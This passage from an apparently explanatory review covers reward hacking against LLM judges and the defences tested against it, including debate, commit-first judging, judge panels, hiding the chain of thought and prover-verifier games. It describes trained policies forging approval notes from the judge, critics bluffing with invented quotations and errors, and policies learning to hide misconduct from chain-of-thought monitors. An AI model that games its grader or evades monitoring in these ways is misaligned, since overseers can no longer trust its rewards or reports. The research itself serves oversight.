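A better judge reduces these errors but can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Both judges saw the rubric and had to explain each verdict before giving it. Three frontier models checked the results, and a verdict counted as an error only if the judge had accepted a criterion that all three rejected.

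With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that were credited in error rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, while with gpt-oss-120b it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges made similar kinds of errors, such as accepting a response that met half of a two-part criterion or reading in a claim that the response never made. In the second case, the judge fills gaps in the argument, so the policy can get credit without making the argument in full.

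Although gpt-oss-120b accepted invented rules from Liu and colleagues' policies, it was fairly robust here. One likely reason is that a medical rubric lists specific facts, and a refusal contains none of them.

But the responses still got worse in other ways. The three frontier models preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained one on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for including something, and less than 9 per cent to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. After training, the policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

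Changing the rubric during training somewhat limits the decline in answer quality. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard. On science questions, the gold-standard score fell by 21.5 points from its peak while the reward from GPT-4o-mini remained high. When they left out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would earn a high reward every time, the gold-standard score still fell by 16.4 points.

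Randomly omitting criteria can't add one that nobody wrote, such as a criterion that rewards admitting ignorance. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions that the available evidence can't settle. In one example, a response that confidently gave a probability of 0.0 per cent earned 64 points more than an honest one under the same rubric.

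## Does an opposing argument protect the judge?

A rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of. In debate, a second model looks for faults in the response itself and argues against it before the judge decides. This can protect the judge, but not reliably. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy at Google DeepMind with and without an opponent, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer with one. But the opponent also learned to bluff, and in other experiments some judges gained nothing from hearing an opposing argument.

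### Why a lie might be hard to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a human to judge directly. Two models play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Without an opponent, a judge reading the picture problem solution that ends in 31 might skim the last line. An opponent could point out that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, leaving the judge only one sum to check. In larger disputes, according to OpenAI, the debate can narrow to ever simpler factual claims until the judge can assess one directly. In OpenAI's example of choosing where to go on holiday, a judge can't easily tell whether "Alaska" is the best answer, but could settle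 a dispute about, say, whether the hotels there are open in March.

The opponent's reward comes from the same judge, though, so it has as much incentive to mislead as the policy. It can win the debate by convincing the judge that a correct solution contains an error.

Even an honest opponent may not be enough to protect the judge. In an *obfuscated argument*, the conclusion is wrong but neither side can find the flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being false. Every step looks fine, but the chance that they are all true is only 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 per cent. An honest opponent can object that there is probably an error somewhere, but the same objection applies to correct arguments of that length, so it doesn't help the judge tell them from wrong ones.

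Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed *prover-estimator debate* in 2025 to deal with this problem. A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator only has to say how probable each claim is, not find the false one. Elasky and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. The proposal is theoretical, and the experiments below don't test it because they use simpler kinds of debate.

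### Consultancy and the early experiments

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge hears no opposing argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces this baseline to 2023 work by Michael and colleagues, in which the judge could also question the consultant. A reward model that reads an answer and its justification is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, except that it usually can't ask questions.

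In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to subjects such as mathematics, code and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and found smaller gains over consultancy. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of debate's early advantage came from debaters passing on evidence the judge lacked, rather than from better checking. A reward model is normally given the whole problem, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much debate would help it.

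Consultancy was also an easy baseline to beat. In these early experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, regardless of which answer it would have chosen. In one of them, the judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), led by Samuel Arnesen, used a better-calibrated judge, which again couldn't read the story, and trained the debaters with a variant of DPO. Debate was the only method under which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger.

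People may benefit from debate more than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examines whether debate can lead judges to the truth despite their prior beliefs, and reports that it helped humans but not weaker models. The judges in a training run are usually models, so success with human judges is limited evidence that debate would work in training.

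### Training with an opponent

The DeepMind experiment used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The policy was a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters stayed fixed. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge solved about two-thirds of them on its own. The policy solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

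One model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which read the solution and wrote a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The model could reason privately in either role, but the judge saw only the problem, the solution and the critique, with no reference answer. The judge reasoned in writing and then named a winner. It was supposed to pick the solver if the final answer was right and the critic if it was wrong.

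The researchers ran the judge eight times on each debate and used each side's share of the votes as its reward. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without a critique. Another run based the reward on the answer key, to show roughly how well the policy could do with a perfect judge.

The researchers measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

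$$\text{MCC} = (T - F)\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Here $T - F$ is the judge's discrimination, $a$ is the policy's accuracy and $p$ is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. In the earlier invented example, where the judge came to accept 42 of 60 wrong answers instead of 15, the MCC would fall from 0.54 to 0.11. It would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct answers. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

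In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy declined after an early peak. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but this was only two percentage points. The researchers calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They had three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key.

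The lack of a decline probably matters more than the higher peak. On tasks without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and would likely train the baseline policy well past that point.

Debate also made training slower. To keep the two roles stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training could delay reward hacking by itself, so a baseline with the lower learning rate would have been a useful control. Still, accuracy under debate levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and did not fall afterwards, which is hard to explain by slower training alone.

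### What the policy learned without an opponent

Without a critic, the solver learned to use authoritative language, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also learned to impersonate the judge or the absent critic by adding comments from them approving its solution. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time, and by 60 per cent of the way through, it almost always did.

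In one published example, a boss delivers nine numbered letters during the day, placing each one on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The policy reasoned that any combination of letters 1 to 7 could be left over, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would always come first in the afternoon.

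But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive when some of the older letters are already done. If $k$ of the first seven letters are left, there are $k+2$ possible orders, so the correct answer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

After reaching 128, the response added forged notes in which the critic could find no flaws and the judge found the logic clean, and it predicted an "Easy win". The real judge accepted the answer. In its assessment, it repeated the policy's steps, including the assumption about letter 9, and at one point put letter 9 last in the order, even though a new letter goes on top of the pile. The judge never mentioned the forged approvals, so they may have made no difference, and the wrong plan may have been convincing enough without them.

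During the policy's training, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's parameters never changed, so the policy's responses must have caused this, which is strong evidence that a response can steer a judge's written reasoning. The shorter assessments may not have caused the mistaken verdicts, though, since confident, tidy solutions might produce both.

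Learning to convince the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. The gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on new ones was much smaller when the judge gave the reward than when the answer key did, and this difference was larger when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on all kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. This fits the other training experiments, in which policies picked up a judge's preferences faster than they learned to answer correctly.

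### What the critic learned

The critic was most helpful when it gave the judge something small to check. One problem asked for the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The solver showed that one of the sums had to be at least about 3.62, assumed it could equal that value, and got a product of about 15.86. The critic objected that the sum could never be that low. The judge found that reaching this value would require three equal numbers whose product is 1, but those numbers would all be 1 and add up to 3. It ruled against the solution. The true minimum is about 15.97. Without the objection, the judge would have had to notice on its own an unproved assumption in an otherwise sensible derivation.

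The judge could also resist a bad critique. In another debate, the solution was correct, but the critic claimed it mishandled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the claim.

The critic earned a reward only when the judge voted against the solution. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Training produced the same behaviour whether the prompt was to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic mostly pointed out skipped steps or unjustified claims, which convinced the judge. It sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem, but this seldom won a majority of the votes.

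The word limits were essential because, in preliminary runs without them, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training will end with the players hacking the judge unless developers restrict them. Even when limited to 150 words, the critic used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although the solver's accuracy held up. But a critic with so little space may be unable to explain a subtle error, which seems likely to matter more for an essay or a research plan than for a competition problem.

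The researchers also tried telling the solver to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. In one case, it wrote in the visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about the usual peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than deceiving the judge. But the same recovery occurred without a critic, so debate doesn't explain it.

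### A judge with almost no room to reason

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than 50 words. This is a rare comparison of policies trained against the same judge with and without room to reason. Without a critic, the policy hacked the weakened judge very quickly.

A critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding a rebuttal, in which the solver answers the critic, slowed it further. The solver's accuracy was also higher with a critic and highest with a rebuttal, when it nearly matched the accuracy reached with the normal judge and a critic. A rebuttal did not help the normal judge, perhaps because one critique was already enough to keep it reliable.

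These runs support the view that written reasoning makes a judge harder to convince. The reasoning doesn't make the judge safe, because without a critic the policy eventually hacked the normal judge too.

The texts were less encouraging than the scores. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed the solver had misread the problem, and put its accusations in capital letters. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. The judge was easy to sway, which makes sense, since it could hardly work through the mathematics in 50 words. When the solver was allowed a rebuttal, it adopted the same style and accused the critic in bold and capitals. Yet the judge's short replies then dealt more with the mathematics. Perhaps the rebuttal helped because the judge could learn from it which accusations were false, though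 the experiment doesn't establish this.

When the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it invented errors in the arithmetic, and training did not correct this. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver still became about as accurate as it did with an ordinary critic.

### What didn't help

Several other ideas failed. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one. The policy hacked this reward faster than in the baseline, even though a correct solution might be expected to expose a wrong one. The judge often chose on grounds other than correctness. In another, the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting used capacity that the policy needed for the mathematics.

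Debates that allowed a draw, or that used a critic with fixed parameters, did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver, but these runs were preliminary.

They also tested whether the critic could learn to tell the truth persuasively. They kept the solver fixed and used the answer key to reward the critic. When the reward depended on the critic's own verdict, it learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When the reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too hard to sway. Some resistance is presumably useful, because a judge easily swayed by true objections might also be swayed by bluffs.

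The rules of the debate add to the difficulty, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Even after a critic identifies a real error, the judge may still have to solve most of the problem.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit a weaker judge with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy, since the untrained policy could already solve most of them. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. This may explain part of the difference. But DeepMind's critic also took over the debates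 until the researchers limited its length, so both experiments show that an unrestricted critic is a problem.

A policy can improve while its judge deteriorates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harsh critiques reduce the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 80 to 40 per cent, and of wrong ones from 30 to 10 per cent. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still get more reward on average than wrong ones, so the policy still has an incentive to be correct. The critic is damaged more, because training has taught it to attack correct solutions, and it would make a poor reviewer.

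### Judges that stop checking

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without training any of the models. A proposer answered a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen, so consultancy was a fairer baseline here than in the early experiments.

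The table shows how much macro-F1 changed when the researchers added a critic. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for spotting correct answers and spotting wrong ones. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
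|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and it rejected about as many correct answers as before. Replacing the critic with a second consultant used a similar amount of computation on the programming problems but didn't match the gain from debate. A simpler prompt reduced the gain for the first pairing to 7.3 points.

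In the other two pairings, the judge checked less when it had a critic. It treated the critic's opinion as evidence and summarised it instead of testing it. For a judge like gpt-oss-20B, then, a second argument can take the place of the reasoning that was supposed to protect it.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairings, general differences in ability could also explain the results.

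Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them 94 to 99 per cent of the time. This agrees with DeepMind's finding for its normal judge, but not for its weakened one.

### Does the critic need training?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training by selecting from a large pool of texts. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that a solution was correct, without reasoning first or seeing a reference answer.

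The solver's part of the imitation works by drawing $n$ solutions at random from the pool and keeping the one with the highest score. If the pool has $N$ solutions, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to $N$ for the highest, the probability of keeping the one with rank $k$ is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and $n = 10$, the top-ranked solution is chosen 18 per cent of the time and one of the top five 65 per cent. A larger $n$ represents stronger training. Critiques are chosen in the same way, but with preference for those that lower the judge's score the most. Either side can therefore be strengthened without changing the other, which is difficult in real training.

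On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection against the judge raised its approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this and also helped with formal proofs, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The main test covered only 28 problems, so it could easily have missed small effects.

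This seems to contradict DeepMind's finding that a fixed critic doesn't help. One possible reason is that over thousands of training updates, a policy can develop tricks that hardly ever appear among 50 sampled solutions, and a fixed critic is never trained to rebut them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that a policy would learn on some problems and reuse on others. The impersonation in DeepMind's baseline looks like such a trick. Sonnet 4.6 was also much stronger than the judge it was helping, and a critic with a smaller advantage might need training more.

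One of the published critiques shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In the simplest case, with two arms, the walk starts in the middle with one point on either side. The formula gives 6 steps, but the correct average is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first point, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other. A weak critique calculated 6 and wrongly concluded that the formula worked here, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. A strong critique calculated 4, which is also wrong, but it correctly declared the formula broken, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this second critique as a successful counterexample.

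Another case resembles a small-scale obfuscated argument. The critic recognised that a program used a search method that can miss the best value, but couldn't find an input that made the program fail. It presented a "concrete failing case", but its own working showed that the program handled the case correctly. Selecting stronger critiques lowered accuracy on this problem.

The group also repeated the programming test with a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. Reasoning raised the judge's accuracy when there was no critic but made little difference when there was one, which suggests that the stronger model's objections helped this judge more than its own reasoning did.

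## What makes a reward model harder to persuade?

The most effective measure so far is probably to make the judge write down its own answer before it uses the response. In one test, this cut the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent. But it works only if the judge can solve the problem and the answers can be compared. Adding more judges helped much less. Hiding the justification, training the judge on convincing errors and checking the policy for lies can also help, though each has drawbacks.

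### Answering before judging

In commit-first judging, the judge sees the problem and the response as usual, but it must write "My answer:" and a value before it compares answers. It accepts the response only if the response's answer matches its own. Zhou tested this on answers from the policy that had learned to fool Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B was again the judge, and it had no reference answer.

| What the judge did | Wrong answers accepted | Problems in the test |
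|---|---|---|
| Scored the response | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Scored it after an instruction to recompute | 71.9% | 128 |
| Wrote its own answer first, with the response in view | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solved the problem without seeing the response | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The recompute instruction told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the response if it was unsure. This did little, although the instruction asked for much the same thing as commit-first judging. (The ordinary prompt had already told the judge to solve the problem independently.)

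The policy got roughly 90 of the 128 problems wrong, so a rate of 1.2 per cent means that the judge accepted about one wrong answer. The sample is too small to distinguish 1 per cent from 3, but it is large enough to show that the drop from 72 per cent is real. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters improved almost as much. Its discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91, and it accepted 3.5 per cent of the wrong answers.

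### Why the judge's own errors set a limit

In the picture problem, a commit-first judge can accept 31 only if it also works out 31. This gives an upper limit on its false-positive rate. Let $t$ be the correct answer, $c$ the policy's wrong answer and $S$ the answer the judge writes. The judge accepts when $S = c$. Since $c$ is wrong, the judge must also be wrong whenever this happens, so

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = P(S = c) \le P(S \ne t) = 1 - s$$

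where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of the problems, so the limit is 0.07. The measured rate was lower still because the judge has to make the same mistake as the policy. If the judge miscounts and gets 40, it still rejects 31.

The limit applies to a judge whose answer isn't influenced by the response, so Zhou uses it to test for anchoring. Such a judge would accept at most 7 of every 100 wrong answers. The judge instructed to recompute accepted about 72, an excess $\Delta$ of 0.649. Zhou proves that the judge's answer must then share at least $2\Delta^2$ nats of information with the policy's answer, which is 0.84 nats or 1.2 bits.

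This inference holds only if the judge solved the problem and compared answers, which it may not have done. In Zhou's standard format, the judge gave its score before its explanation and had to stop after 256 tokens, and the recompute version apparently kept that format. A judge that has to give a score first may never work out its own answer. If so, the excess would show that the judge skipped the check, rather than that the response had shifted the judge's answer towards its own.

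One of Zhou's results supports this reading. The commit-first judge could see the wrong answer while writing its own, yet it answered correctly 97 per cent of the time. If seeing a wrong answer strongly biased the judge towards it, the judge should have made many more mistakes. Commit-first judging also changed three things at once by making the judge write an answer, placing that answer before the verdict, and replacing the judge's opinion with a comparison. To separate the effects of these changes, an experimenter could let the judge write a full solution with the response in view and then accept or reject the response freely.

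The drop from 72 to 1 per cent may come mostly from giving the judge room to calculate. That would not change the advice for a developer with an answer-matching task, but it matters a good deal for the broader question of whether reasoning protects a judge.

### Using it as the reward

Zhou repeated the self-play training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the response, and rewarded the policy when its answer matched the judge's. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. By the same stage, the ordinary judge was accepting 89 per cent of wrong answers.

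The result was similar when Gemma-3-12B was the policy and Qwen3-4B the judge. In two runs where Gemma had learned to fool its own judge, Qwen3-4B accepted 62 and 64 per cent of the wrong answers when it scored them, but at most 1 per cent when it solved the problems blind. Here too the comparison isn't quite fair, because the blind judge had its reasoning switched on and could use 2,048 tokens, while the scoring judges were limited to 256.

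Under the new reward, the policies stopped learning to fool the judge, but their accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same. Zhou trained policies only against the blind version of the judge. A judge that commits to an answer first but can see the response might be less secure in training, because a policy could learn to write text that steers the judge's calculation, which is impossible when the judge doesn't read the response.

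### When the judge can't solve the problem

A judge of this kind rejects every correct answer that it can't reproduce. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems, it accepts about $s$ of the correct answers and at most $1-s$ of the wrong ones. Its discrimination is therefore at least $2s-1$, assuming it does equally well on the problems with correct answers and those with wrong ones. This minimum is 0.86 for a judge that solves 93 per cent of the problems and 0.20 for one that solves 60 per cent.

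In effect, the judge writes its own answer key and grades from it. This works while the policy is weaker than the judge, but once the policy becomes stronger, it loses reward for correct answers to problems the judge gets wrong.

Programming answers are also hard to compare. Two correct programs can look entirely different, so the judge can't just check for a match. Zhou had judges sketch their own algorithm before judging a program, and in another version had them write a complete program first. For each problem, the judge then chose the program it rated best from the same pool of 16 as before. The table shows the gap between the judge's approval of the chosen programs and the share that worked.

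| Judge | Judged directly | Sketched an algorithm first | Wrote a program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 30.8 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 22.5 | 19.7 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, since most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the 8B judge, but a gap of more than 20 points remained, and the 14B judge did little better. The judges could use up to 24,576 tokens on their own solutions, so this partial improvement can also take a lot of compute.

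Persuasion is even harder to prevent when a request has no single right answer. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, Liu and colleagues' policy still misled GPT-4.1 when GPT-4.1 was told to write its own answer first. Nothing required GPT-4.1 to base its verdict on that answer.

Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a rubric or to executable tests instead. Tests seem promising for programs, but the approach seems less promising for essays and advice, since a rubric written in advance didn't protect Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judge.

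### Adding more judges

A panel of judges would be hard to fool if the judges made independent mistakes. Three judges that each accepted half of the wrong answers would then all accept the same one only an eighth of the time. Zhou required Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all to accept an answer, and gave none of them a reference answer. After self-play, the panel accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers on average over three runs. In the run with the smallest effect, the rate rose from 44 per cent before self-play to 55 per cent afterwards.

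Llama, the strictest judge, accepted 57 per cent on its own in the first of these runs. Adding two judges from other companies lowered that error rate by less than 2 percentage points.

The problem is that the judges find the same wrong answers plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the wrong answers look good and half look bad, and that each judge accepts 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. But the chance that all three accept is

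$$0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.37$$

which is about three times the eighth that independent judges would give. If training makes 90 per cent of the wrong answers look good, the panel's rate rises to 66 per cent.

In Zhou's data, all three judges on the panel accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have jointly accepted 47 per cent, so much of the panel's failure came from the judges' individual errors rather than their shared preferences. Self-play training caused two of the three judges to each accept more than 90 per cent of wrong answers. Of the 255 answers that the whole panel newly accepted, 117 were to problems where no judge had accepted the policy's earlier attempt.

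Zhou also used a panel of three judges as the training reward, and the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The rate for Qwen3-14B, a separate judge not used in training, also rose, from 56 to 85 per cent. The policy's accuracy didn't change. Training against three judges at once seems to have taught the policy to make errors that judges in general accept.

Other voting rules would not have solved this. Zhou proves that if every judge finds a wrong answer plausible, no rule can reliably reject it as long as an extra acceptance never counts against an answer. Such rules include unanimity, majority votes, and averages. The proof assumes that judges respond only to plausibility, so it does not apply to a panel where one judge works out its own answer and can veto the others.

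Panels did help on programs from a policy that had not been optimised against a judge. Three judges together accepted 16 per cent of the wrong programs, while the best single judge accepted 26 per cent. Two older studies that Zhou cites also found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

A panel takes more computation than a single judge and rejects more correct answers. Going by Zhou's published rates, the mathematics panel accepted only 64 per cent of correct answers after self-play, compared with 96 or 97 per cent for the Qwen and Gemma judges alone. A panel's one real advantage over commit-first judging is that it needs only verdicts, so it works on essays as easily as on arithmetic. But agreement between judges has already failed as a safeguard on open-ended requests.

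Making a judge stricter is no substitute for making it more discerning. When Zhou gave Llama-3.1-8B a strict prompt for judging programs, it rejected all the wrong ones but accepted only 10 per cent of the correct ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92 per cent of the wrong ones and 97 per cent of the correct ones. The wording changed how often the judge accepted programs but hardly changed its ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones.

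### Hiding the justification or supplying the answer

A developer can also show the judge only the final answer, which removes the persuasive argument. The earlier experiments on fixed answers suggest that this lowers the false-positive rate but doesn't reliably help the judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge that can't solve the problem alone may have little other evidence of whether the answer is correct.

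Hiding a policy's justification from the judge during training removes the policy's incentive to make it persuasive, but also its incentive to make it clear, as Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded only correct outputs. This can't be done for a proof or an essay, because the judge is supposed to assess the argument itself.

Giving the judge a reference answer works much better, because the judge then only has to compare the response with that answer. It can still make mistakes, as when the verifier read a punctuation mark as the correct answer, 0.3. Someone also has to know the answer, so developers can't use this method for the tasks where they most need a judge.

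### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

Many policies now reason at length in a chain of thought before responding. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documentation that the company thinks developers should have before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

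Hiding a policy's chain of thought from the grader is meant to stop the policy from learning to evade monitoring of that reasoning. Suppose a policy writes in its chain of thought that it can't find a source and will make one up. That sentence helps a monitor looking for misconduct, but a grader that reads it will probably lower the reward. The policy may then learn to omit the sentence while still inventing the source. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader removes that direct pressure.

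A policy can still persuade a grader that doesn't see its chain of thought, because the grader reads the response and any justification in it. But hiding the chain of thought from the grader may preserve it as a second source of evidence about the policy, which a monitor can use as long as the monitor's findings don't feed back into the reward. This also works for tasks with no right answer. The drawback is that the grader can't use the chain of thought to find out how the policy reached its answer, even when it would show that the policy guessed.

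The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses cases in which graders saw chains of thought during the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitoring.

Following the rule may not be enough, either. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

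### Training the judge on convincing errors

Developers can train the judge on wrong answers meant to fool it, instead of restricting what it sees. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with full solutions, not just empty responses, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

The researchers trained two kinds of prover against a smaller verifier on school mathematics problems. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier to separate correct solutions from wrong ones, and repeated the cycle. The verifier produced only a score. It scored solutions without a reference answer, although its training labels came from the answer key.

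During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions.

The game teaches the verifier to distrust convincing arguments, and it also gives the helpful prover an incentive to write solutions that the verifier can distinguish from the sneaky ones. A clear step that the verifier can check becomes more useful to the helpful prover than a fluent one that the sneaky prover can imitate.

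The helpful prover gained less accuracy than a model trained only for correctness. The method also produces a sneaky prover. People became worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, so the developer ends up with a model that is good at misleading people.

For tasks with no single right answer, the main difficulty is getting reliable labels. The sneaky prover is rewarded for being wrong, which is easy to check only with an answer key. If people label essays or advice instead, the sneaky prover can win by fooling them, and the verifier will then learn to repeat their mistakes. Training a judge on experts' written reasons, as in the work on rationale consistency, is easier to extend to such tasks but also depends on what the experts notice.

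### Checking whether the policy is lying

Anything in a response can fool a judge, but the judge could also use evidence from outside the response. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called SOLiD, which uses a lie detector. The detector is a simple classifier that estimates whether a response is deceptive from the original model's middle-layer activations at the response's last token.

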